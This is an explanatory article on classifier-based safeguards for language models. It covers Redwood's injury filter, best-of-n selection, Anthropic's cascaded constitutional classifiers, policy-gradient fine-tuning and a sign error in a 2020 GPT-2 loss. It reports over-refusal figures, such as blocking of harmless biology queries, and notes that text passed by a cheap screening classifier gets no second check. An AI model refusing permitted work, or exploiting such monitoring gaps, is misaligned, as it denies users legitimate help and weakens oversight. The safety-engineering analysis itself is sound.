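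At the strict threshold, the baseline classifier missed two of the 2,447 snippets with injuries in the unselected test set of 100,033. It also rejected 25.5% of the harmless snippets, but readers hardly notice that the discarded sentences are missing.

Stories are an easy case for the filter. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview, Ziegler agreed that a story can go in many directions, so plenty of good sentences remain after the filter removes a quarter of them. He guessed that such a strict threshold would noticeably hurt results on a task where the text has to reach a particular outcome. The quality test also covered only the next sentence, and he expected that a whole story written through the filter would get "kind of boring".

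The generator may have made the test easier too. Redwood had accidentally trained it mostly on fan fiction about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler acknowledged that the test might therefore cover too narrow a range of injuries, and that a weaker generator would have set a lower standard of quality for the filter to maintain.

Redwood also used KL divergence when choosing among classifiers. For each set of training data, it trained 25 versions with different learning rates and random seeds, then compared their misses, each at the threshold that limited its divergence from the unfiltered generator to 0.5. For a single prompt, that divergence corresponds to a pass rate of about 61% under the −ln A formula. Comparing versions at the same divergence is fairer than giving them all the same threshold, because one version may simply give higher scores than another.

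### Why the filter rejected more than half of its draws

At these thresholds, the classifiers rejected about 25% of random snippets, but 50–60% of the sentences generated during filtering. The second figure is higher because the filter keeps drawing sentences until one passes, so difficult prompts contribute more sentences. The random snippets include one continuation of each prompt.

In a hypothetical set of 100 prompts, 90 are calm scenes, where the classifier accepts 82% of continuations, and ten are fights, where it accepts only 10%. If the model writes one continuation per prompt, the classifier rejects about 25 of the 100. With filtering, the program generates continuations for each prompt until the classifier accepts one, which takes about 110 continuations for the calm scenes and 100 for the fights. The classifier then rejects about 110 of the 210 continuations, or 52%.

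The average number of draws per output is the average of 1/A over prompts, where A is a prompt's pass rate. This is at least 1 divided by the average pass rate. With an average pass rate of 75%, that lower bound is 1.33 draws per output, but Redwood's filter needed between 2 and 2.5. A developer who estimates the number of draws from the average pass rate of random samples will underestimate it, perhaps badly if a few prompts have very low pass rates.

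Difficult prompts also produce more than their share of the injuries that get past the classifier. As Ziegler explained on AXRP, every extra draw is another chance for an injury to get through. Suppose the classifier misses one injury in a thousand and accepts three quarters of harmless sentences, whatever the prompt. If 1% of a calm scene's continuations contain an injury, about one filtered output in 74,000 will contain one. If 90% of a fight scene's continuations do, the figure is about one in 84.

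Ziegler and his colleagues therefore could not read the filter's failure rate directly from the test set. They generated 100 further continuations of the relevant prompts, estimated each prompt's pass rate, and weighted each accepted snippet by 1 divided by that rate. A snippet from a prompt with a 10% pass rate counted ten times as much as one from a prompt where everything passed. For the baseline classifier, they estimated 3.0 injuries per 100,000 filtered outputs, or 0.003%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.007%. Without the filter, about 2.5% of the generator's sentences contained a new injury, so the filter made new injuries roughly 800 times rarer.

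With the unweighted figures, Bayes' rule gives 0.0028%, so the correction made almost no difference. This was partly luck, because the result rests on two misses that happened to occur on fairly easy prompts. The weights range up to 100 and add up to roughly the number of test prompts. One more miss, on a prompt with a weight of 100, would have raised the estimate from 0.003% to about 0.1%. Ziegler and colleagues warn that their test may well have missed a few such cases and that the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval.

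### Redwood's second thoughts

Redwood Research announced these results in 2022 in an optimistic post, then added a note at the top saying its tone had been "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". Later that year, its *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* gave a more sober account. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced text in which someone was injured, and they "fell well short of that target". Failures still turned up in random samples, and people who searched for misses kept finding them, including some blatant ones. Training the classifier on these misses made new ones harder to find but did not measurably reduce failures on ordinary prompts.

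The team did not think it had shown the goal was impossible either, since poor training choices might explain the results. Ziegler told AXRP that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

Both the optimism and the disappointment are reasonable. As an ordinary content filter, the classifier performed very well. It needed only one or two extra draws and caused almost no loss of quality. But a service that used it to produce a million sentences a day would still describe about 30 injuries a day, even if nobody was trying to elicit one. Redwood intended each injury to stand for a catastrophe, and by that standard 30 a day would be far too many.

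### Taking the best of several samples

A program can also use the scores without a threshold. In best-of-n selection, described in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), the program generates n texts for a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. This only requires the scores to rank texts correctly, so it suits reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores have no natural cut-off.

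Best-of-n has no cut-off, which is a weakness when some text must never appear. If all n continuations of a sword fight injure someone, best-of-n still returns the highest-scoring one, while a threshold rejects them all. When the classifier outputs only yes or no, the two methods are nearly the same. Best-of-n, with ties broken at random, returns an accepted text unless the classifier rejects all n, which happens with probability (1 − A)ⁿ. In the science-fiction example with n = 4, this would happen about 1.5% of the time, and about 8% of the output would be bad, compared with 7% using a threshold.

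The methods differ more when the classifier gives finer scores than yes or no. A threshold doesn't change the relative probabilities of the texts it accepts, whether they pass barely or easily. Best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring text. With an injury classifier, it would favor sentences in which an injury is barely conceivable, and a story made of such sentences could be very dull.

However, best-of-n always takes n draws, and it can change the model less than a threshold that takes the same number on average. If ties are rare, its KL divergence from the base model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 for n = 4. A threshold that accepts a quarter of texts also takes four draws on average, but its divergence is 1.39. This is higher because the threshold accepts only texts from the top-scoring quarter, while the best of four draws falls outside that quarter 32% of the time.

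*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes choosing among the n texts at random, with a preference for higher scores. A parameter λ sets the strength of this preference, and as λ shrinks to zero the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. With a yes-or-no label, each accepted text is e^(1/λ) times as likely to be chosen as each rejected one. This makes rejected text rarer but doesn't exclude it, so the method is little use against injuries, though it could suit a mild preference about style.

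In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) use win rate to judge how well best-of-n produces text that people prefer. Win rate is the kind of head-to-head comparison that Redwood used to measure quality. Sriraman and Block prove that if n is well chosen and the language model and reward model meet weak conditions, no method does substantially better with the same data and computation. The choice of n matters because a large n makes best-of-n more likely to pick a text that the reward model has badly overrated.

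### Filters in deployed systems

AI companies now run classifiers on what their chatbots write, but they have reasons to use them differently from Redwood. When Anthropic's classifiers detect a request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or an answer that gives such help, the system refuses or sends the request to a weaker model. Resampling would make little sense here, because a request for a nerve agent recipe is a difficult prompt in the sense above, and each new sample would be another chance for a dangerous answer to get through. But without resampling, a false reject does much more harm, because a person with a harmless question gets no answer or a worse one. Redwood could tolerate rejecting a quarter of harmless text, but a company that did the same would soon lose most of its customers.

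Anthropic's first system of this kind increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how the company reduced both. They compare four designs, with computing costs relative to their own version of the older design:

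| Design | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Part of the saving comes from a more efficient version of the larger classifier, which on its own takes about a third as much compute to run as the classifier in the second design. The rest comes mainly from running it on only some of the traffic. In the third design, a small classifier runs on all of the traffic and passes about 10% of it to the larger one, which takes three times as much compute to run. The small classifier still accounts for about 77% of the total compute because it runs on everything.

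The fourth design replaces it with a linear probe, which computes a score from a weighted sum of numbers the chatbot already computed while writing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word or word piece, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the outcome then depends on a weighted average of their two scores. Almost all of the remaining computation comes from that 5.5%, which is why the fourth design needs about an eighth as much as the third. Anthropic estimates that the design adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0.

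Anthropic also describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, measured against the original system's 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the 0.073% in the table, which Cunningham's team found for its own version of the older design. The two intermediate designs also had lower refusal rates than the final one. The reduction in computation is more impressive than the reduction in refusals.

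When a classifier that uses little computation screens text for a stronger one, anything it passes gets no second check, as *Exstill* (2026) points out. The same paper reports that OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to decide what a more compute-intensive safety model should examine, and sometimes runs that model separately from the conversation to avoid delays. A check that runs in parallel may finish after the user has read the answer, too late to filter it. OpenAI also monitors its Astra model for misaligned behavior whenever the model uses tools, and acknowledges that this takes significant computation.

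Some users can face a high refusal rate even when the average is low. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder, graduate-level one. A chemist could find the system nearly unusable while most people never noticed a problem. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection, which suggests that the small ones were not capable enough at chemistry.

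Anthropic accepted far more false rejects when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so it could release the model quickly, and that they would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries and these safeguards covered more topics. When a safeguard triggered, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

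For biology, the company went further and at first blocked almost every query, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It deliberately blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. By early August it had rewritten the rules that define what the classifier should block, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this reduced the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm. Loosening the old classifier's threshold would also have let more harmless questions through, but it would have let through more dangerous ones too.

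## Turning a yes-or-no label into a policy-gradient update

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so that it writes fewer of the sentences that a filter would have to discard. It uses a policy gradient, a rule for adjusting the weights that raises the average reward of the text the model writes. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training.)

### From the pass rate to a loss

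The quantity to raise is the pass rate,

J = Σ P(s) × C(s)

where the sum runs over every possible sentence s. The labels don't depend on the weights, so if ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights,

∇J = Σ C(s) × ∇P(s)

The sum is too long to compute, but sampling could estimate it if each term contained the factor P(s), since the model draws each sentence with exactly that probability. A rule from calculus supplies the factor. The derivative of ln P is the derivative of P divided by P, so ∇P(s) = P(s) × ∇ ln P(s). This is the log-derivative identity, and substituting it gives

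∇J = Σ P(s) × C(s) × ∇ ln P(s)

The right-hand side is the average of C(s) × ∇ ln P(s) over sentences that the model writes. A developer can therefore estimate it by sampling a few hundred sentences, running the classifier on each and averaging this product.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name REINFORCE to a slightly more general rule. It changes each weight by a learning rate, times the reward minus a baseline b, times the gradient of the log-probability. Training software usually expects a loss to minimise, and in that form the rule is

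L(s) = (C(s) − b) × ℓ(s)

where ℓ(s) = −ln P(s) is the sentence log-loss. The software treats C(s) − b as a fixed number and differentiates only ℓ(s). If that number is 1, the update is ordinary language-model training on a sentence that the model wrote. If it is negative, minimising L raises the log-loss and makes the sentence less likely. Peng and colleagues printed a loss of roughly this shape for their GPT-2 experiment.

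The value of L is a poor measure of progress, because it depends on both the labels and how predictable the sampled sentences were. It can rise while the pass rate improves, so developers have to track the pass rate too. The sentences must also come from the current model, because each update changes the probabilities, and averages over the old sample no longer estimate the right sum.

### What the baseline changes

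Subtracting b from every reward looks as if it should change the result, but on average it doesn't. The extra term is

Σ P(s) × b × ∇ ln P(s) = b × Σ ∇P(s) = b × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of the expected reward for any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled output. That condition matters. Setting b equal to C(s), for instance, would cancel every update.

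The baseline b changes how a single sample affects the model. With b = 0, a rejected sentence has a coefficient of zero, so the model learns only from accepted ones. Older work on learning machines called this scheme "reward-inaction". With b = 1, accepted sentences have no effect and rejected ones have a coefficient of −1. With b between 0 and 1, the update raises the probability of accepted sentences and lowers that of rejected ones.

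We can check this by hand with four sentences. We use the earlier example of a man facing a guard, but split its violent ending in two, and assume that training can adjust each sentence's logit separately. The pass rate is 0.6, and the exact gradient on a sentence's logit is its probability × (its label − the pass rate). For the waving sentence, which has probability 0.4 and label 1, the gradient is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16.

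| Sentence | Label | Probability | Exact gradient | Push when sampled, b = 0 | Push when sampled, b = 0.6 | Push when sampled, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He waved | 1 | 0.4 | +0.16 | +0.60 | +0.24 | 0 |
| He left | 1 | 0.2 | +0.08 | +0.80 | +0.32 | 0 |
| He stabbed the guard | 0 | 0.3 | −0.18 | 0 | −0.42 | −0.70 |
| He punched the guard | 0 | 0.1 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.54 | −0.90 |

The last three columns show how a sentence's own logit changes when the model draws it. The other three logits move the opposite way, each in proportion to its sentence's probability. With b = 0, drawing "He waved" raises its logit by 0.6 and lowers those of "He left" by 0.2, the stabbing by 0.3 and the punch by 0.1. The logit of "He left" therefore falls even though the classifier accepts that sentence. With b = 1, drawing the stabbing lowers its logit by 0.7 and raises those of "He waved" by 0.4, "He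 left" by 0.2 and the punch by 0.1, even though the classifier rejects the punch. Weighting each draw by its probability gives the exact gradient in all three cases. For "He left" with b = 0, the sum is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

The more likely accepted sentence gets a larger push, 0.16 against 0.08, although the classifier rates both equally. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the pass rate rises from 60% to about 67%, and waving goes from 2 times as likely as leaving to 2.17 times. A filter would have kept the ratio at 2. Over many steps, this drift can make the model's output much less varied.

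Rejected sentences follow the same pattern. The push on each is its probability times the pass rate, so a sentence that the model writes once in a thousand draws gets a push of only 0.0006 here. That is a problem for correcting rare failures. But a real language model uses the same weights for all sentences instead of a separate logit for each, so an update against a common sentence about a stabbing will usually make rarer ones less likely too. Fine-tuning against rare failures depends heavily on this generalisation, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

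### One label for every word

The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so the loss becomes

L(s) = (C(s) − b) × [ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ]

where ℓₜ is the log-loss on word t. Every word has the same coefficient. If the model writes "He pushed the old man into the path of the bus" and b is 0.6, each word from "He" to "bus" gets −0.6. "Old" did nothing to deserve it.

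Over many samples, most of this unfair blame cancels, because "old" also appears in texts where the man is pushed out of the path of the bus. On average, a word's logit rises if texts that continue with that word pass more often than those that continue with the alternatives. Suppose the model follows "He pushed the old man" with "out" 60% of the time and "into" 40% of the time, and the classifier accepts all the "out" sentences and none of the others. Each time the model reaches that point, the average push is +0.24 on the logit of "out" and −0.24 on that of "into". The average push on "old" is zero if "young" would have led to the same pass rate. The logit of "pushed" may fall if "helped" would have led to a higher pass rate, which seems fair.

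The push on a word is also proportional to one minus its probability, so a word with a probability of 99% hardly changes in probability even if it appears in a bad text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) points out that this protects basic grammar.

So each word gets the right credit or blame on average, but only over many samples, and longer texts need more. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of a related training method, says that giving every word the same credit makes it extremely difficult to tell which ones mattered. This problem is serious for a mathematical argument thousands of words long, but much milder for a single sentence.

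One remedy is to train a second predictor, the critic, which estimates the final reward from the text so far. If the estimate drops sharply at "into", that word can receive most of the penalty. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built such a critic in *Aligning Generative Language Models with Human Values* by adding a small network to GPT-2. Their reward came from classifiers trained on moral and immoral (or toxic and harmless) examples. With the critic, the share of outputs that counted as aligned rose from 87.4% to 93.5% on a set of moral stories, from 79.8% to 93.1% on everyday duties, and from 85.7% to 90.3% on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

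The critic helped the model satisfy the classifiers. But the same classifiers supplied the reward and scored the results, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain people would have noticed.

### Averaging over length

Many programs divide the sentence log-loss by the number of words. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this comes from common practice, not from the derivation. The division is harmless if all texts have the same length, because it then only makes every step smaller. This was the case in OpenAI's 2019 experiments on style, where Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 write exactly 24 tokens each time.

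If lengths vary, dividing by the number of words changes the goal. Repeating the derivation for a text s of n(s) words shows that training now raises the average of (C(s) − b) / n(s). With b = 0, an accepted sentence contributes 1/5 if it has five words and 1/20 if it has twenty, so training favours short sentences. With b = 1, a rejected sentence contributes −1/5 if it has five words and only −1/20 if it has twenty, so the model can reduce its penalty by padding rejected sentences without writing any fewer of them. The proof that the baseline makes no difference on average also fails, because the extra term is no longer the gradient of a constant.

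Dividing every text's loss by the same number, such as the maximum length allowed, avoids this. Another option is to divide a batch's total loss by its total number of tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the three rules on two texts of four and seven tokens with equal rewards. Under per-text averaging, each token has a gradient of 0.25 in the short text and 0.14 in the long one, while the other two rules give every token the same gradient. The book doesn't recommend one rule over the others, and says that developers often choose whichever trains most stably.

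### Noise and batch-average baselines

An update that is right on average can still be badly wrong on any one batch. In the four-sentence example, the variance of a single-sample update, summed over the four logits, is 0.31 with b = 0, 0.25 with b = 1, and 0.11 with b = 0.6, the pass rate. Using b = 0 would therefore take nearly three times as many samples as b = 0.6 to get an equally precise gradient. The best constant here is about 0.54, which hardly improves on 0.6. Williams had no analysis to favour one baseline over another, and reported only a general belief that comparing rewards with a running average worked better.

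Even with b = 0.6, the typical error of a single-sample gradient estimate is 0.33, which is larger than the exact gradient's length of 0.26. Averaging 100 samples reduces the error to 0.033. Estimates are noisier still for real models, which have billions of weights and can produce far more than four sentences.

The pass rate changes during training, so developers estimate it from the batch. *REINFORCE++*, as *MM-Doc-R1* (2026) describes it, uses the average reward of the whole batch. This is simple, but pass rates differ between prompts. In the earlier example of calm scenes and fights, the average is about 75%, so nearly everything the model writes about a fight gets a coefficient of −0.75. The resulting updates cancel in the long run, but until then they are mostly noise.

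Methods that sample several texts per prompt can use a separate baseline for each prompt. In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the baseline for each text is the average reward of the other texts sampled for the same prompt. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) explains that this adds no bias because the baseline doesn't depend on the text it applies to. Subtracting the average reward of all K texts, including the text itself, gives the leave-one-out result multiplied by (K − 1)/K, so only the step size changes.

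Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek introduced, subtracts the group average and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage, and it replaces C(s) − b in the update. With yes-or-no labels and groups of eight, the two methods give the following coefficients:

| Accepted texts out of 8 | RLOO: each accepted text | RLOO: each rejected text | GRPO: each accepted text | GRPO: each rejected text |
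|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.57 | −0.57 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.29 | −0.86 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.14 | −1.00 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to lopsided groups, where nearly all the texts pass or nearly all fail. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division to remove this bias. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that lopsided groups can be the most informative ones. An example is a hard mathematics problem with one correct answer in eight. Similarly, a developer using a safety classifier may well want a failure to count for more when a prompt goes wrong only one time in eight.

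A bigger problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that a group in which every text passes produces no update. If a classifier rejected exactly the 2.5% of sentences from Redwood's generator that contained a new injury, and injuries were spread evenly across prompts, about 82% of groups of eight would have no rejections. The true share would be higher because injuries cluster in violent scenes. Developers can reduce it by picking prompts that often lead to rejected texts, much as Redwood searched for violent passages to label.

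### Using each sample more than once

Generating text takes a lot of computation, and plain REINFORCE uses each sample for a single update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017, makes several updates from the same batch. It corrects for the change in the model with a ratio w, the probability of a word under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. For a word with advantage g, PPO maximises

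min( w × g, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × g )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. At the first update w is 1, and the gradient is the same as for REINFORCE with that advantage.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model gave a word a probability of 10% when it generated the text. If the text scored above the baseline, the updates raise that probability until it reaches 12%, where clipping removes this sample's gradient. If the text scored below the baseline, the same happens at 8% as the probability falls. The gradient isn't clipped when other updates have moved the probability in the wrong direction. Updates from other samples can still move the probability past either threshold.

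Ziegler and colleagues generated two million continuations to train GPT-2 with PPO, and went through each batch four times. Newer systems have further reasons to correct for stale samples. They often generate text on one set of machines while updating the weights on another, so the text comes from a slightly old model. Even with identical weights, the generation and training software can compute slightly different probabilities.

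Clipping can limit how much the model learns to use rare words. A word that starts at a probability of 0.1% reaches its limit at 0.12%, and may then get no more gradient from the batch, even if the model needs to learn it. CISPO, a newer method, limits the size of the ratio but keeps some gradient for every word. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole text, to match the single reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that both methods came from organisations training very large models, where word-by-word ratios are unstable, and that they matter less in small experiments.

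PPO normally also includes a critic, which is the main reason some developers have moved away from it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the critic is usually about as large as the model in training, which adds a lot of memory and computation. GRPO keeps the clipping but replaces the critic with the group average. Wolfe, in *REINFORCE*, quotes an argument that something close to plain REINFORCE may do just as well, because the instabilities PPO guards against matter less when training starts from a capable language model.

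All of these methods are in use. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) calls PPO and GRPO the most popular methods for language models, and *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* describes GRPO and RLOO as the common choices without a critic. *SAPO* (2026) says PPO is still widely used and that its critic helps identify which steps led to the outcome in long tasks. Dymetman calls GRPO the dominant algorithm for yes-or-no checkers.

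*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses 32 prompts per step with eight answers each, divides by the group's standard deviation, averages over length and has no KL penalty. The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format. A developer could replace the correctness check with a reward classifier without changing the rest.

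These practical details can matter more than the theory suggests. Zhu and colleagues trained one copy of a mathematics model only on its correct answers and another only on its incorrect ones, which corresponds to b = 0 and b = 1. The shares of correct and incorrect answers add up to one, so raising the first is the same as lowering the second, and the expected gradients are identical, but the two copies performed differently. On a standard set of problems, the original model solved 63.2% on a single attempt, the copy trained on correct answers 74.1%, and the copy trained on incorrect answers 75.7%. With 256 attempts per problem, the copy trained on correct answers solved 91.2%, while the copy trained on incorrect answers solved 96.9%, the same as the original model.

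The explanation must be something the expected gradient leaves out. The training used only eight answers per problem, made several updates from each batch and, judging by the printed loss, averaged over length. With so few samples, training on correct answers raises the probability of those that happen to be sampled and lowers the probability of correct answers that aren't. Training on incorrect answers takes probability away from them and spreads it over everything else the model might have written. Zhu and colleagues give roughly this explanation, but their experiment doesn't separate it from the effects of length averaging and reused samples.

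### When the sign is wrong

In every method, the direction of learning depends on the sign of the reward. If a programmer reverses the sign, training still runs smoothly but teaches the model the opposite behavior. In the four-sentence example, the stabbing sentence would gain 0.18 and the waving sentence would lose 0.16.

In 2019, a reversal of this kind led OpenAI's GPT-2 to learn overnight to write only sexually explicit text. Ziegler and colleagues report that they introduced the bug when they reorganised their code. A reversed reward normally produces gibberish, which is easy to spot, but the model stayed fluent because the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty.

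OpenAI didn't publish the faulty line, but the algebra is easy to reconstruct. With the KL penalty, the total reward was r − β ln(π/π₀), where r is the reward model's score, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and the base model assign to the text. Reversing the total's sign gives −r + β ln(π/π₀), which rewards the model for moving away from ordinary English. If the penalty inside the total also has the wrong sign, its two reversals cancel, giving −r − β ln(π/π₀). Training then favors text that scores as low as possible while staying close to normal text.

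The task was to continue passages from books in a positive tone, so the reversed reward was higher for negative continuations. It was highest for explicit text, which labellers rated very low, and the model soon produced such text however innocent the opening was. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. OpenAI suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production, so that any labeller could halt a training run.

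Reversing a yes-or-no reward would probably have a less dramatic effect. OpenAI's reward model gave graded scores, so reversed training could push the language model towards the worst-scoring text. A classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 gives descriptions of a bruise and a massacre the same score, so reversed training would favour whatever rejected text the model already wrote most often. That could be harder to notice in a quick look at the output. A simple precaution is to run one update on a single accepted sentence, with the baseline b below 1 and no KL penalty, and check that the sentence's log-loss goes down.

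## The 2020 GPT-2 experiment and its loss function

In 2020, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a yes-or-no classifier, and people then found fewer non-normative sentences in its output. But the loss function in their paper has the wrong sign. A program that differentiated it as written would, on average, make rejected sentences more common, so the results aren't evidence that the printed formula works.

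### The training loop

The team used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million weights. For each collection of text, the procedure was as follows:

1. Fine-tune GPT-2 in the ordinary way on the collection, so that it writes in that style.
2. Give the adapted model a set of prompts and generate 60 tokens for each.
3. Cut each continuation at its first punctuation mark.
4. Run the classifier on what remains, which gives a label of 1 for normative and 0 for non-normative.
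5. Compute a loss from the label and the log-losses of the words.
6. Update part of the network and leave the rest fixed.
7. Return to step 2 with the same prompts and the updated model.

The loop generates new text in every round, as REINFORCE requires.

Cutting the text in step 3 gives the classifier something similar to the single sentences it was trained on. Taken literally, though, the rule also cuts at commas, so "She smiled at him, then pushed him off the roof" becomes "She smiled at him". Any classifier should accept that, and the pushing would affect neither the label nor the update.

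Freezing part of the network limits how far the model can move from where it started, which matters here because the loss as printed contains no KL penalty. Freezing is a cruder safeguard than a KL penalty, since even a few trainable layers hold enough weights to change the output a great deal.

Reusing the prompts lets the developers track progress by comparing continuations of the same opening from one round to the next. However, the model may overfit to those openings, so a developer who copies the procedure should keep some prompts out of training and test on them.

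### The printed loss

Let L(s) be the average log-loss per word of sentence s. The loss in the October 2020 version of the paper is

loss(s) = L(s) + u(s)

u(s) = ρ × decay factor × (1 − C(s)) × L(s)

The penalty strength ρ is a constant, and the decay factor shrinks the penalty. For an accepted sentence, 1 − C(s) is zero, so the loss is L(s). For a rejected sentence, the loss is L(s) × (1 + ρ × decay factor). If ρ × decay factor is 1 and a sentence has an average log-loss of 1.5, its loss is 1.5 if the classifier accepts it and 3.0 if it is rejected.

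Training on this formula makes a bad sentence more probable, even though the formula gives it a higher loss. The sampled words and their label are already fixed, so gradient descent can reduce the loss only by lowering L(s), which means raising the sentence's probability. The model could also lower its average loss by writing fewer bad sentences, but the gradient of this formula contains no information about that.

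In ordinary training, a larger multiplier on an example's loss makes the model learn more from that example. Redwood used this effect by repeating injurious snippets in its classifier's training set. In the GPT-2 experiment, the larger multiplier is on the sentences the model is supposed to unlearn.

The signed loss from the REINFORCE derivation, (C(s) − b) × ℓ(s), avoids the problem because a rejected sentence has a negative coefficient whenever b is above zero.

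### Testing the sign on four sentences

The earlier example of the man and the guard, which has a 60% pass rate, shows how much the sign matters. To match it, we use each sentence's total log-loss for now instead of the average per word, and set ρ × decay factor to 1. The last column gives the pass rate after one exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1.

| Loss | Coefficient if accepted | Coefficient if rejected | Pass rate after one step |
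|---|---|---|---|
| Printed loss, with a gradient through u | +1 | +2 | 53% |
| Printed loss, with u treated as a constant | +1 | +1 | 60% |
| Printed loss, with a minus sign before u | +1 | 0 | 67% |
| Signed loss with b = 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 67% |

In the first row, every push from the earlier example changes sign. The logit of "He waved" falls by 0.16 and that of "He stabbed the guard" rises by 0.18. Both coefficients are positive, so each sampled sentence becomes more likely when the model learns from it. But the probabilities must add up to one, so the sentences with the larger coefficient gain at the expense of the others. In general, the expected update is the gradient of the pass rate multiplied by −ρ × decay factor, so a stronger penalty would make the model worse faster.

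The second row covers programs that treat u as a fixed number. Training software does this whenever a developer detaches a quantity from the gradient calculation, and the REINFORCE loss requires it for the reward. But a fixed number added to a loss has no gradient, so it increases the reported loss without affecting the weights. The model is then trained in the ordinary way on everything it writes, whether the sentences were accepted or rejected. On average, this does not change the pass rate.

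The first version of the paper, from January 2020, has this problem either way, because its penalty for a rejected sentence is an added constant, which has no gradient. The October version multiplies the penalty by L(s), which gives it a gradient, but in the wrong direction.

Adding a minus sign before u would fix the formula. If ρ × decay factor then equaled 1, the coefficient for rejected sentences would be zero, and the model would learn only from accepted ones. Larger values would make the model less likely to produce rejected sentences.

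### The effect of sentence length

The printed loss averages over words, which complicates the test because it in effect divides each sentence's coefficient by the sentence's length. "He waved" and "He left" have two words each, while the two violent sentences have four.

If u is a constant, the label has no effect. The accepted sentences have an effective coefficient of 1/2 and the rejected ones 1/4, and one step raises the pass rate from 60% to about 62%, only because the accepted sentences are shorter. If u carries a gradient and ρ × decay factor is still 1, the rejected sentences have a coefficient of 2/4, the same as the accepted ones, so the average update is zero. Any stronger penalty makes the pass rate fall.

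Real text won't match this example so neatly, but the example suggests how the share of non-normative text could fall without the model learning anything from the labels. Descriptions of non-normative acts often mention a victim or a weapon, which takes extra words. If rejected sentences are longer on average, training that favours short sentences will reduce their share. A control run with shuffled labels or a comparison of sentence lengths before and after training would separate this effect from learning.

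### Adding the loss to the logits

According to the paper, the program also adds the loss to each logit before backpropagating the loss. Ordinary training doesn't include this step, and the step's effect depends on which logits the program changes.

Adding the same number to the logit of every word in the vocabulary doesn't change the probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 5 to each makes them 7, 6 and 5, which give the same probabilities because every exponential is multiplied by e⁵, and this factor cancels when each is divided by their total. The gradient of the log-loss doesn't change either, even if the added number depends on the weights.

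The result is different if the program adds the number only to the logit of the word that the model chose. Suppose the chosen word has a probability of 50%, in a sentence whose average log-loss is 1.5. Without any addition, one training step would push the word's logit up in proportion to 0.50. Adding 1.5, the loss of an accepted sentence, raises the word's computed probability to 82% and reduces the push to 0.18. Adding 3.0, the loss of a rejected sentence, raises the probability to 95% and reduces the push to 0.05. These figures treat the added number as fixed. Words in accepted sentences now get the larger push, so the labels affect training in the intended direction.

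The printed formula would also have the right sign if the program used it as a negative reward in a standard REINFORCE update. A rejected sentence would then have a reward of −3.0 and an accepted one −1.5. This fits the paper's description of its method as a policy gradient with "reward and punishment values". As an unwelcome side effect, the model would learn to prefer predictable sentences as well as normative ones, because an accepted sentence with an average log-loss of 3.0 would get the same reward as the rejected one.

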